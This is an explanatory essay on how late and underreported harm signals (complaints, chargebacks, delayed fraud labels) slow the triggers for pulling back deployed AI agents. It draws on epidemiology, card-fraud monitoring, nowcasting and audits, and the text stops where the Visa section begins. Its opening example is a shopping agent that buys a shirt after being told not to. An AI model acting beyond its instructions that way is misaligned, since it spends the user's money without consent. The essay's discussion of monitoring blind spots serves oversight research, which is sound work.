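# Late and Underreported Harm Signals as Triggers for Pulling Back Deployed AI Agents

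## How delay and underreporting distort a count of harms

An AI agent is a system that takes actions in the world for someone, such as buying goods, deciding claims or driving a car. Companies sometimes have to reduce an agent's reach after deployment by pausing it, restricting what it may do, returning to an earlier version or withdrawing it. Any such reduction is a pull-back, and the observation or threshold that sets it off is a trigger.

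A crash or an error message can trigger a pullback within seconds. Often, though, an agent does harm while every computer involved records a normal transaction, and the evidence comes later from outside, as a complaint, a traffic citation, a successful appeal, or a chargeback (a card payment that the cardholder's bank reverses after a dispute). An operator who counts these lagging harm signals learns of a harm only after a reporting delay, and learns only of the share of harms that somebody reports, called the reporting rate. Insurers and health authorities have long worked with such counts. Insurers must allow for accidents that have happened but haven't yet led to a claim, and health authorities follow epidemics through forms that take days or weeks to reach them. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) traces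 the statistical methods to the insurers.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The retailer receives a valid access token and fills the order, the payment goes through, and nothing looks wrong until the shopper disputes the charge. If the shopper keeps the shirt without complaining, the mistake goes unreported. Even after a dispute, the retailer's record shows an order from the shopper's account, the agent provider's shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's shows the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none ties the charge to the task. A bank may likewise see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026),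 from the payments news site PYMNTS.

### The four quantities behind a count

Suppose the operator of such an agent has a chart of disputes per day. Four quantities produce the line on it. Exposure is the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred, here the number of purchases. The harm probability is the chance that any one purchase goes wrong. The reporting rate is the share of bad purchases that shoppers ever report, and the reporting delay is the time between a bad purchase and its report. Write $n_t$ for the purchases made on day $t$, $p_t$ for the harm probability on that day, $r$ for the reporting rate, and $F(s)$ for the share of all eventual reports that arrive within $s$ days of the purchase. The expected number of reports by day $T$ is then

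$$R(T) = \sum_{t \le T} n_t \; p_t \; r \; F(T-t).$$

Two factors lower the count of harms from each day's purchases. The reporting rate lowers it permanently, because some harms are never reported. The delay term $F(T-t)$ lowers it temporarily. It is the fraction of the remaining harms that have been reported so far, which is close to one for an old day and close to zero for yesterday.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, arrive at the same product while studying how to evaluate a predictive model whose results come in late. In their field, a label is the confirmed outcome of a case. They write the chance that a case of age $s$ is both bad and already confirmed as the probability of a bad outcome, times the probability that anybody ever supplies the label, times the share of labels that arrive by that age. They keep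 the last two factors separate, rather than treating a label that never comes as infinitely delayed, because the accuracy of an estimate depends much more on why a label is missing than on its timing.

### The shopping agent, recomputed

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 purchases a day and 0.2% of them go wrong, which is 20 bad purchases a day. The 0.2% is the base rate, the frequency of the bad outcome without the change under suspicion. Shoppers report a quarter of the bad purchases. The reporting delay follows an exponential distribution with a median of 30 days, so the share of eventual reports that arrive within $s$ days is $F(s) = 1 - 2^{-s/30}$. Half arrive within a month and three quarters within two months. After the system has run for a while, five reports come in each day, nearly all of them about purchases from earlier weeks.

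An update now doubles the harm probability to 0.4%. Bad purchases rise to 40 a day. Reports will eventually rise to ten a day, but on the first evening after the update the chart looks exactly as it did before.

If harms are independent of one another, the number of reports in a period follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its expected value. A common convention is to raise the alarm when the count exceeds its baseline by three standard deviations. By day 28, the operator expects 140 reports from the old error rate, with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the alarm threshold is about 175.5. The formula gives 176 reports by then, so the expected count crosses the threshold that day. By that point, the update has caused 560 extra bad purchases. Shoppers will eventually report 140 of those and have so far reported about 36.

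Even day 28 is optimistic, because that is when the average count reaches the line. On that day, the actual count is as likely to be below the line as above it. The probability that it is above the line reaches 90% at about day 38, after 760 extra harms.

Changing one assumption at a time shows the effect of each imperfection. The table repeats the calculation for a small agent that makes 100 purchases a day.

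| Purchases a day | Harms reported | Median delay | Days until the alarm | Extra harms by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | all | none | 1 | 20 |
| 10,000 | a quarter | none | 2 | 40 |
| 10,000 | all | 30 days | 17 | 340 |
| 10,000 | a quarter | 30 days | 28 | 560 |
| 100 | all | none | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | a quarter | none | 180 | 36 |
| 100 | all | 30 days | about 112 | 22 |
| 100 | a quarter | 30 days | about 261 | 52 |

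For the large agent, delay lengthens the operator's wait much more than underreporting does. If every shopper complained but the delay remained, the operator would still need 17 days, compared with two days if only a quarter complained but did so at once. Without delay, extra reports grow in proportion to elapsed time while the noise grows only with its square root. The wait is then inversely proportional to the reporting rate, so cutting reporting to a quarter makes the wait four times as long. With a long delay, extra reports grow at first with roughly the square of elapsed time, because each day adds new bad purchases and gives older ones more time to be reported. The wait is then inversely proportional to the cube root of the reporting rate, so cutting reporting to a quarter lengthens it by a factor of about 1.6, which is close to the increase from 17 days to 28.

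Underreporting postpones the alarm more than delay does when reports are so scarce that collecting enough of them takes longer than the delay itself. This is the case for the small agent. Eliminating the delay moves its alarm from day 261 to day 180, while getting every shopper to report moves it to day 112. With these error rates, the two problems postpone the alarm equally when an agent makes about 260 purchases a day, or one ordinary mistake every two days.

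Even a large agent generates few reports of rare, serious harms. Suppose a mistake happens once in 100,000 purchases, again with a quarter reported and a median delay of 30 days. In the first month the large agent makes about three such mistakes, and there is an 82% chance that the operator has received no report of any of them. Under a rule from Prati and de Faria for fixed delays, the time needed to be reasonably sure of at least one confirmed event is the delay plus a waiting time that grows as the reporting rate falls. If every report takes exactly 30 days, a 95% chance of seeing one report of this mistake requires 150 days. The delay accounts for 30 of those days, and full reporting would remove 90 of the other 120.

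### Why reports cannot separate danger from publicity

The harm probability and the reporting rate appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. Ten reports a day may mean that 0.4% of purchases go wrong and a quarter of the victims complain, or that 0.2% go wrong and half complain. Collecting reports for longer does not help tell these cases apart, because both produce the same pattern of reports.

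*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) examines residents' reports of fallen trees and similar problems to city departments. It proves that, if repeated reports of the same incident are discarded, these data alone cannot separate the rate of incidents from the rate of reporting. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for disease counts over time, because models with different reporting probabilities fit the data almost equally well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly warns that reports in its public database of suspected side effects cannot be used to calculate how often those effects occur. An FDA guide to such data adds that publicity and the time a product has been on the market can influence how many people report.

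Publicity can increase the number of harms reported. In 2017 New Zealand's drug-buying agency moved 45,000 patients on the antidepressant venlafaxine to a new generic version. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, tracked side-effect reports to the national monitoring centre. The centre received an average of six a month in the five months before any press coverage, and about 25 a month after newspaper stories in early 2018. Between September and November, the country's most watched news programme ran four items on the switch, and reports averaged 79 a month over the four months from September. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts had mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24.

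Patients had been taking the generic since the year before, so a sudden change in the drug is an unlikely cause. MacKrill and colleagues favour the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm produces symptoms or leads people to blame a medicine for symptoms they would have had anyway. Their data do not rule out that some viewers had suffered real side effects for months and learned from television where to report them. The monthly figures also varied widely around their average. A real thirteenfold rise in harm would have produced the same chart, which makes such counts hard to use in a pull-back decision.

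A lack of reports can also mislead. In February 2011 the formula of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed in Israel. Doctors began to see patients with underactive or overactive thyroids but did not connect the cases with the new formula because they did not know about it, according to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*. They were not required to report suspected reactions, and only some of the cases reached the health ministry. Similar changes had led to hundreds of reports in Denmark in 2006 and New Zealand in 2007, but the Israeli ministry had not received that information either. When another thyroid medicine, Levothyrox, changed its formula in France in 2017, the press covered it widely. French patients reported some 32,000 adverse effects that year, 42% of all those collected in the country, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, and researchers who looked for a pharmacological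 reason did not find one. The report counts are therefore a poor basis for judging which reformulation did more harm.

Shoppers are in the same position as the Israeli doctors. They do not know when an agent's software has changed, so a slightly worse purchase looks to them like bad luck. The operator knows which version made each purchase and can link complaints to a software change, but only if shoppers complain. Changes elsewhere in the payment chain can also affect the count. PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) describes new evidence that the e-commerce platform Shopify gives its merchants for disputes over agents' orders. If merchants win more disputes with this evidence, completed chargebacks will fall even if no agent has improved.

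Separating how often incidents happen from how readily people report them requires information from outside the count. Liu and colleagues use the duplicate reports that the theorem sets aside. Once a first report establishes that a tree has fallen, the rate of further reports before an inspector arrives shows how readily people in that street report things. They estimate this rate by dividing the number of further reports by the time during which they could have come in. If ten known incidents stay open for five days each and draw 20 further reports, residents report at a rate of 0.4 a day per incident, and the average wait for a first report is two and a half days. In New York the method showed that people report comparable incidents three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. A wrong shirt produces no duplicates because it has only one buyer, but a fault that affects many buyers,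 such as a misread product listing, might produce them.

A variable that affects reporting but not harm can also help. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) cites a proof that such a variable makes it possible to separate the harm rate from the reporting rate in a standard model of underreported counts. The position of the dispute button in a shopping app could be such a variable, though the estimates would depend on the mathematical form that the model assumes. Without such a variable, an operator can take a reporting rate from a survey or a past investigation and divide the number of reports by it. If one in four harms is reported, ten reports represent an estimated 40 harms. Any error in the reporting rate directly affects this estimate.

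If the reporting rate stays constant, reports can reveal a change in harm even though they do not reveal its true level. According to *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020), observed cases early in an epidemic grow at the same exponential rate as true cases, whatever constant fraction the authorities observe. The shopping agent's alarm on day 28 relies on the same principle, since it compares reports from before and after the update. It works as long as shoppers did not become more or less inclined to complain in between.

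### Nowcasting

Delay, unlike underreporting, leaves a pattern that an operator can learn. Nowcasting estimates how many events have already happened but will be reported later. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes the data as a triangle. The oldest day has the most days of reports, each more recent day has one fewer, and today has only today's reports. Nowcasting estimates the missing reports, which completes the square.

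Without a correction for reporting delay, the most recent counts on a chart are always too low, because the reports received so far underestimate each day's final figure, as *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) explains. Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin (2020) saw this effect in Swedish figures and called it "a dangerous illusion of an always improving outlook" in *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay*.

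In late 2021, Germany set thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 COVID-19 hospitalizations per 100,000 people in seven days to determine how strict public restrictions had to be. Officials applied them to the number first published for each day, which left out hospitalizations reported later. Wolffram and colleagues found that this first number included only 50 to 60% of the hospitalizations eventually recorded for that day. The share was more than 75% in Bremen but less than 50% in Saxony. A first figure of 3 therefore implied a final figure below 4 in Bremen but above 6, the next threshold, in Saxony.

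The basic correction for reporting delay divides a recent day's count so far by the share of reports that usually arrive by that point. If four cases have been reported and 40% are usually in by then, the estimate is ten. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. They use past days with complete records to calculate what share of reports arrives on the same day, one day later and so on. They then make the same estimate for a series of earlier dates, using only the reports that had arrived by each date, and compare it with the count after later reports came in. The size of those past errors gives the range of uncertainty around the new estimate.

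Four weeks after the shopping agent's update, the estimates are least reliable for the most recent purchases, because dividing by a small share magnifies chance variation in the count. Each day's purchases will eventually draw about ten reports. For purchases from the day of the update, nearly half of these have arrived, and the estimate's typical error is 46%. For purchases a week old, the share that has arrived is 15%. The operator has one or two reports, each of which adds almost seven to the estimate, and the typical error is 82%. For yesterday's purchases, the share is 2.3%. Most likely nobody has reported anything and the estimate is zero, but a single report would raise it to 44.

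Nowcasting does help the operator, partly because it requires sorting reports by purchase date, whereas the daily chart sorts them by arrival date. Most reports that arrive in the weeks after the update concern earlier purchases, so they add noise but no information about the update. If the operator counts only reports about purchases made since the update, the expected count passes three standard deviations above the baseline on day 14, where the baseline is the number of reports that the old error rate and usual delay would have produced by then. This halves both the wait and the extra harm, using the same complaints. The counts are still small, around 19 against a baseline of 9.5, so false alarms will be somewhat more common than three standard deviations usually imply. Sorting by purchase date also gives some protection against publicity. A news story should increase complaints about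 both old and new purchases, unless it is about the update, whereas a faulty update should increase only complaints about new ones.

Nowcasting assumes that reporting delays stay the same. Suppose the app gains a one-tap complaint button and the median delay falls from 30 days to 15, with no change in harm or in the share of people who complain. The number of reports about week-old purchases would then be 1.85 times what is usual for that age, and the nowcast would show harm almost doubling. Slower reporting causes the opposite error. When patients overwhelmed hospitals in the German state of Saxony in mid-November 2021, reporting slowed abruptly and most nowcasts were too low.

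Wolffram and colleagues tested eight nowcasting methods in real time, with every team filing estimates daily for five months. Most methods removed roughly 80% of the error in the uncorrected figures, and the best removed about 90%. Absolute errors were largest for the most recent days. Nearly all the teams gave uncertainty ranges that were too narrow. Most also ignored reports that took longer than about 40 days, which lowered their estimates slightly. The two methods with the most realistic ranges based them on their own past errors, as Johnson and colleagues recommend. Borrowing a delay pattern from another population is riskier. When Johnson and colleagues applied the national pattern to small children, whose cases were recorded faster than average, the error score more than doubled. An operator launching an agent in a new country, with delay data only from the old one, would face the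 same choice between a borrowed pattern and none.

Even a perfect nowcast would give only the number of harms that people will eventually report. The model in *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) can add a separate layer for cases missing from the final count, but that layer needs information from outside the reported data.

### Late reports and missing reports

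If delay is unrelated to the outcome, an estimate based on confirmed cases describes the agent as it was some weeks ago, and it catches up as more cases are confirmed. But if the chance that a case is ever confirmed depends on what happened, or on what the agent decided, the confirmed cases suffer from selection bias, and waiting will not correct the bias.

Prati and de Faria measured the effects of delay and underreporting in simulations of a model that approves or flags cases, as a lender might. They looked at recall, the share of truly bad cases that the model had flagged. When every outcome eventually became known, but bad ones took about 60 time steps and good ones about 5, the recall computed from confirmed cases was off by 0.003, averaged over 200 runs. When outcomes were known at once, but only for a random tenth of flagged cases, recall was 0.434 too low on a scale from zero to one,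 because most of the bad cases the model had caught were missing from the sample. Combining the delay with the missing outcomes gave an error of 0.438, barely more than the missing outcomes alone.

Delay that depends on the outcome can distort a measure. In a single run of a different simulation with similar delays, measured recall was 0.859 when the true value was 0.711, though much of that gap may be due to chance. The distortion is easier to see in a simpler measure, the share of known outcomes that are bad. In the first week after a purchase, the operator hears only from shoppers with a complaint, so nearly all known outcomes are bad. The operator should therefore divide the count of harms by exposure, meaning all purchases, and never by the number of purchases whose outcome is known.

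For the shopping agent, the more serious problem is that people notice some mistakes more readily than others. Suppose its 20 daily mistakes are 5 duplicate orders and 15 purchases at a needlessly high price. Shoppers report four in five duplicates but only one in fifteen overpriced purchases, because overpaying is easier to miss. That makes five reports a day, a quarter of all mistakes, just as before. Now an update eliminates the duplicates but raises the overpriced purchases to 40 a day. Harms have doubled, yet reports fall from five a day to fewer than three. Shoppers are no less willing to complain, but the overall reporting rate has dropped from 25% to under 7% because the mix of mistakes has changed. An operator who watches the total number of reports would conclude that the update was a success.

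Statistical methods can correct for selection bias, but they require a good deal of knowledge. One method weights each confirmed case by the inverse of its chance of confirmation, so a case with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. In simulations by Prati and de Faria, this reduced the error in recall to 0.03 when the evaluator knew the true chances. In a harder variant, where confirmation also depended on the outcome, an evaluator who wrongly assumed that it depended only on the model's decision overstated recall by 0.227. Another method fills in each missing outcome with the model's own estimated probability, after checking those probabilities against known outcomes. It left an error of 0.013 when the only problem was missing outcomes for flagged cases, but it made a nearly correct figure slightly worse when the only problem was a delay that depended on the outcome. Both methods also need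 some outcomes from every kind of case, for instance through a random audit, so reweighting the duplicate orders can't reveal overpayments if nobody ever checks for them.

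## Card-fraud models whose errors are confirmed weeks later

Banks have dealt with late and missing labels for much longer than operators of AI agents have. A card-fraud model scores a payment almost at once, but the bank learns whether the score was right only when an investigator phones the cardholder or the cardholder notices a strange charge. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, write that confirming fraud often takes one to six months. They call this wait the blind period because the model can get steadily worse before any confirmed errors reveal it.

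### What investigators check and what customers report

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes the layers of a working fraud-detection system. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the card's status and the balance. Fixed rules then block payments that look plainly fraudulent, and the bank authorizes the rest. After authorization, scoring rules and a statistical model pick out the most suspicious payments. Investigators call those cardholders and label each payment genuine or fraudulent. Other labels come from customers who dispute a charge. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the bank counts it as genuine.

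Under that default, the bank records a fraud that both the model and the cardholder missed as a genuine payment, and trains its next model on that error.

Investigators can check very few payments. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) uses European card data from 2013, with about 160,000 payments a day, some 304 of them fraudulent, and assumes that investigators can check 100 a day. Even if every alert were correct, the bank would depend on customers to find two thirds of the frauds.

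The two sources of labels also describe different payments. Investigators' labels are recent, while the delayed labels describe fraud as it was at least a week earlier. Frauds make up half or more of the payments investigators check, but only 0.2% of all payments. Because investigators check only the payments the current model ranks as most suspicious, their labels include almost no ordinary payments and almost no frauds that the model scores low.

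Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on the investigators' labels from the past seven days and another on all payments from the 16 days before that, and averaged the two fraud scores. For comparison, they trained a single model on all the labels. The table gives the share of each day's 100 alerts that were fraudulent, averaged over all days.

| Labels used for training | 2013 data | 2014 data |
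|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Delayed labels only | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Both, pooled in one model | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Both, in two models with averaged scores | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The model trained on the pooled data did worse than the one trained on only the 700 payments that investigators had labelled. The pooled data also contained about two and a half million other payments. Even after the training method had discarded most of the genuine payments, thousands of older frauds outnumbered the 700 recent labels. Averaging two separate models instead gave the recent labels half the weight.

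The 2017 study, which used more than 75 million payments from three years, gives some idea of how much delay itself harms fraud detection. A hypothetical model that received the correct label of every payment from the past week performed better than a model trained on a similar number of payments from the week before. The researchers also joined payments from two separate months to create a sudden change in the data. After the change, the model trained only on delayed labels lost 12.5% of its precision, and the averaged model lost 7.7%.

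Investigators' labels were a poor guide to payments outside the alerts. The model trained only on them was good at choosing the top 100 payments but by far the worst at ranking all payments by risk. The inverse weighting described earlier did not help because it reduced the influence of the most suspicious payments, which the model most needed to learn about. The weighting did work when the researchers picked payments at random from those above €500, because the selection then did not depend on whether a payment was fraudulent.

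The precision of a bank's alerts can give an early measure of the model's health, since investigators supply it within days, but it also depends on how much fraud there is. In February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards in the data, every model's precision peaked, and in October 2014, the month with the fewest, all of them did badly. A wave of fraud can therefore make a model look better. To correct for this, the bank needs the total number of fraudulent cards, which it learns only after customers have reported them.

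Checking payments at random would give a fairer sample, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues rule it out in practice because investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine. At the 2013 fraud rate, 100 random checks a day would find about one fraud every five days, whereas the averaged model's 100 daily alerts found about 70 frauds a day.

### Payments that the bank blocks

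When a bank declines a payment, no money moves and the cardholder has nothing to dispute, so the bank never finds out whether the payment was fraudulent. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) uses the term infinite latency for labels that never arrive. A large share of labels can be missing for this reason. In one dataset that Sethi and colleagues used, the bank had declined about half of all transactions.

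Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, follows 10,000 frauds through such a system, using invented but plausible numbers. The bank declines 4,000 of them. Nobody reports 2,000 of the remaining 6,000, because the amounts are small or the cardholders don't notice. Labels for another 1,500 have not arrived when the bank retrains its model. Of the 2,500 labels that have arrived, about 200 are wrong, for instance because somebody recorded a fraud as an ordinary dispute with a merchant. That leaves 2,300 correctly labelled frauds, which over-represent the kinds that are easy to spot and quick to report.

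Labels can also change after they arrive. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which antivirus programs took 20 or 30 days to settle on a label for a new threat.

The number of frauds a bank has confirmed depends on how many it blocks, as well as on the reporting rate and the delay. In Dhama's example, the bank approves 60% of frauds, eventually learns of two thirds of those, and has so far received 62.5% of those reports. The product is 25%, so each confirmed fraud represents four attempted ones. If the bank became stricter and declined 7,000 of the 10,000 frauds, the labels received so far would fall from 2,500 to 1,250. The bank would be stopping more fraud, but a chart of confirmed frauds would omit the honest customers whose payments it now also declines. Sethi and colleagues warn that such false alarms can increase for months before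 a bank notices.

Dhama's method corrects for all these losses by estimating, for each type of payment, the chance that it passes each stage, and combining those estimates with a prediction of the outcome. It assumes that the recorded details of a payment account for any link between the bank's decision and the outcome. It also becomes unstable when the chance of approval is close to zero, because each confirmed case then stands for very many unseen ones. If a rule blocks every payment of a certain type, the bank has no confirmed cases to weight. The only direct way to get them is to let a small random share of those payments through and accept the fraud losses.

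Delays also differ between banks, countries and types of transaction. Dhama points out that attackers can exploit this by concentrating on payments whose labels arrive most slowly.

### Three kinds of drift

Researchers call it drift when thieves change their methods or honest customers change their habits. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. In covariate drift, the bank sees a different mix of payments. In prior probability shift, fraud becomes more or less common. In concept drift, the same kind of payment carries a different risk than before.

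Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day. A thousand of them are for gift cards, and 20% of those are fraudulent. The other 99,000 have a fraud rate of 0.1%. The model's scores match these rates, and it flags every gift-card payment, so it catches 200 frauds a day and misses 99. The table shows what happens under each kind of drift if the model stays the same. The bank would infer the estimates in the table from the model's scores, without labels, using a method explained below.

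| Change | Gift-card payments | Frauds flagged | Estimate | Frauds missed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 99 | 99 |
| Covariate drift: twice as many gift-card payments | 2,000 | 400 | 400 | 98 | 98 |
| Prior probability shift: twice as much fraud of the usual kinds | 1,198 | 400 | 240 | 198 | 99 |
| Concept drift: thieves move to other purchases | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 279 | 99 |

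The bank can see the covariate drift at once, because it can count gift-card payments without knowing which are fraudulent. Thieves favour gift cards, so the doubling of fraud also raises gift-card payments by 20%, but this is weaker evidence because honest customers buying presents could cause the same increase.

In this example, concept drift almost triples the number of missed frauds, but the number of payments of each type, their scores and the number of flags stay the same. A monitoring program that receives only payment counts, scores and flag counts therefore cannot detect the change, however sophisticated it is.

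Investigators now label two of 100 gift-card payments as fraud, down from 20. This looks like good news, but the bank cannot tell whether fraud has declined or moved to other purchases until customers complain about those.

### Estimating errors from the model's own scores

Confidence-based performance estimation uses the model's scores in place of the missing labels. It relies on calibration, which means that among payments with a score of 20%, about 20% are fraudulent. The bank first compares scores with outcomes for older payments and adjusts the scores if they are too high or too low. It then counts each new payment as a fraction of a fraud, equal to its score. A flagged payment with a score of 20% adds 0.2 to the estimated number of frauds flagged and 0.8 to the estimated number of false alarms. An unflagged payment with a score of 0.1% adds 0.001 to the estimated number of frauds missed.

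Over an ordinary day in the example, these fractions add up to 200 frauds flagged, 800 false alarms and 99 frauds missed. The bank can calculate any of the usual measures from these counts. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Recall, the share of frauds that are flagged, is 200 out of 299, or 67%.

When gift-card payments double, the bank's estimate of recall correctly rises to 80% without any labels. After the concept drift, the estimate is still 67%, although true recall has fallen below 7%. Only 2% of gift-card payments are now fraudulent, but the model still gives them a score of 20%. Prati and de Faria, whose interim estimates also count unlabelled cases by their scores, show that the bias in such estimates follows the calibration error. Here the scores are 18 percentage points too high for 1,000 payments, so the bank counts 180 flagged frauds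 that do not exist.

The bank could repair the calibration with new labels, but it lacks them during the blind period. Solozobov concludes that the method tends to overestimate performance when a bank most needs an accurate figure. NannyML's *How to Monitor a Credit Card Fraud Detection ML Model*, a guide from a company that offers this kind of estimation, lists concept drift among the common causes of a fraud model's decline.

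### Experiments with late labels

Solozobov tested how much an operator can learn from proxy signals, which are available immediately and stand in for outcomes not yet known. The data covered 590,540 online purchases over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and divided the rest into five 30-day periods. Three kinds of proxies tracked changes in the model's scores, its uncertainty and 52 input variables.

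Solozobov simulated covariate drift by adding random noise to three of the inputs. The combined proxy score changed noticeably in all five periods, and did so again when some of the labels changed along with the inputs. Solozobov then simulated concept drift by relabelling a growing share of frauds as genuine, which also made fraud rarer, while leaving the inputs unchanged. The proxies detected this in none of the five periods.

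The last result follows from the design because the proxies use only inputs and scores, neither of which had changed. The perfect detection of covariate drift is less impressive because a real bank couldn't run the same test. Solozobov counted a drift as detected if the proxy score differed by more than 0.05 from the score for the same period without the drift, and a bank has no drift-free copy of its data for that period.

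The proxies also responded to changes that did little harm. In the first period, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from zero to one, was 0.179 with added noise and 0.178 without it, yet the change counted as a detection. By the last period of the concept-drift test, F1 had fallen to 0.008, compared with 0.142 without drift, but the proxies showed no difference. A trigger based on these proxies would have fired at the harmless change but not at the serious one. The model was weak from the start, so the exact sizes of these effects would differ at a bank.

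Solozobov also simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days and scored from zero to one how adequate the evidence about a model remained. Without drift, the score fell below the chosen minimum of 0.5 after about 32 days. By day 60 it was 0.42 without drift and 0.24 with concept drift. These figures depend on assumed rates of decay, such as the freshness of the evidence falling to 0.55 in the first 30 days. The simulation therefore gives no measured limit on how long an operator can safely go without labels.

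Sethi and colleagues tried to predict a fraud model's errors directly. Their system, PRODEM, adds a second, more complex model that receives the same inputs as the fraud model and estimates the chance that the fraud model is wrong. They trained the fraud model on the earliest months of data and the second model on the following months so it could learn how the fraud model fails as its training data age. PRODEM counts a false alarm when the second model estimates that a flag is likely wrong, and a missed fraud when it estimates that a decision not to flag is likely wrong. The system typically raises an alert when false alarms exceed 125% of their usual level or when the share of fraud value detected falls below 75% of its usual level. As published, the formula for that share divides by the true value of all fraud, which a bank would have to estimate during the blind period.

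On two datasets from a payment network, PRODEM detected declines in performance better than statistical drift tests did, because it detects changes that have caused errors before rather than any change. But it was trained on old labels and uses only the inputs to estimate errors. In the gift-card example, the inputs would be the same after the thieves moved, so the second model's estimates would not change.

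Signals from after a transaction can contain information that the model's inputs lack. *Mind the Gap* describes models at Meta that predict nonpayment, which is confirmed only weeks or months later. The researchers used customers' behaviour soon after a transaction as a provisional label. Such labels are sometimes wrong, but they are recent, and in a test on live traffic the models trained on them brought in significantly more revenue. A bank or an agent's operator would have to check regularly that the early signals still predict the final outcome.

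Faster learning does not make up for late labels. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) compares models that update after every new label with models that engineers retrain periodically on stored data. The comparison used five artificial datasets of a million cases each, with simulated delays, and about 6.5 million real bank transfers, of which less than 0.1% were fraudulent. Periodic retraining gave more accurate predictions when labels were delayed, although many researchers favour constant updating because it adapts quickly to change. When labels arrive a month late, even a model that updates immediately is learning from month-old transactions. Stored data also let engineers reuse old examples of fraud, which are valuable because fraud is rare.

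### From a fraud score to an agent's purchases

A fraud label records whether the cardholder authorized the payment, and that definition stays the same from year to year. An agent's purchase can go wrong in many more ways. It may be a duplicate, the wrong size, overpriced or an unwanted subscription, and whether it counts as a mistake depends on what the shopper asked for. Each type of mistake has its own reporting rate and delay, so the operator needs to count each type separately.

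Treating a lack of complaints as success is also riskier for an agent than for a bank. Cardholders have a strong reason to dispute a theft, whereas shoppers in the earlier example reported only one in fifteen overpriced purchases. If the operator counted the other fourteen as successes and trained the next version on them, it would be rewarding the agent for overpaying.

Confidence-based estimation is also harder to apply to a shopping agent. A fraud model produces one score per payment, while a shopping agent searches, compares and pays in a series of steps and may never produce a probability that the shopper will be satisfied. The operator could train a second model to produce one, as Sethi and colleagues did, but calibrating it would require many confirmed mistakes of every type.

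An update to an agent can have the same effect as concept drift. Shoppers send the same requests as before, so monitoring requests reveals no change, but the same request now leads to a bad purchase more often. The operator knows the date of the update and still has the old version, whereas a bank does not know when thieves change their methods and cannot bring the old methods back for comparison. Solozobov describes shadow deployment, a standard practice among large payment processors in which a new model runs alongside the current one before replacing it. An operator could likewise give each request to both versions and let only one of them buy.

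Suppose the two versions choose differently for 300 of the shopping agent's 10,000 daily requests. Both would make the same purchase for the other 9,700, so the update's 20 extra mistakes a day must be among the 300. Staff could find them by checking both choices for each of those requests, perhaps within a day. In the earlier calculation, complaints took 28 days to reveal the problem, or 14 if the operator sorted them by purchase date.

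In practice the comparison would be noisier, because an agent may choose differently on two runs of the same version and prices may change between runs. It would also miss anything that affects both versions equally. For example, if sellers learn to write product listings that mislead the agent, the old and new versions may buy the same bad product.

Random audits can catch that problem, but the rarer mistakes are, the more checks they require. If staff check 100 random purchases a day and recognize every mistake, they need about 45 days to notice that the error rate has doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, using the same rule of three standard deviations. That is slower than waiting for complaints. With 1,000 checks a day, they need five days. Audits also reveal overpriced purchases that shoppers would never have reported, and they provide labels for ordinary cases, which fraud investigators rarely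 collect.

An operator that pauses its agent completely, like a bank that declines a payment, doesn't see what would have happened otherwise. Reports about past purchases still arrive, but without new purchases the operator can't learn whether the agent still makes the mistake or whether a repair has worked. If the operator instead limits the agent to a small random share of requests and has staff check every purchase before the agent pays, it keeps receiving labels while putting few shoppers at risk.

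## Visa's dispute thresholds and purchases made by AI agents

The card network Visa already uses late reports as a trigger, although it applies the trigger to merchants and their banks rather than to AI agents. Every month, under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, Visa counts fraud reports and disputes and compares them with sales. The programme covers purchases without a physical card, such as online orders. Its current form dates from June 2025, when Visa combined three earlier programmes into one. The main measure is

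$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{fraud reports} + \text{disputes}}{\text{settled transactions}}.$$

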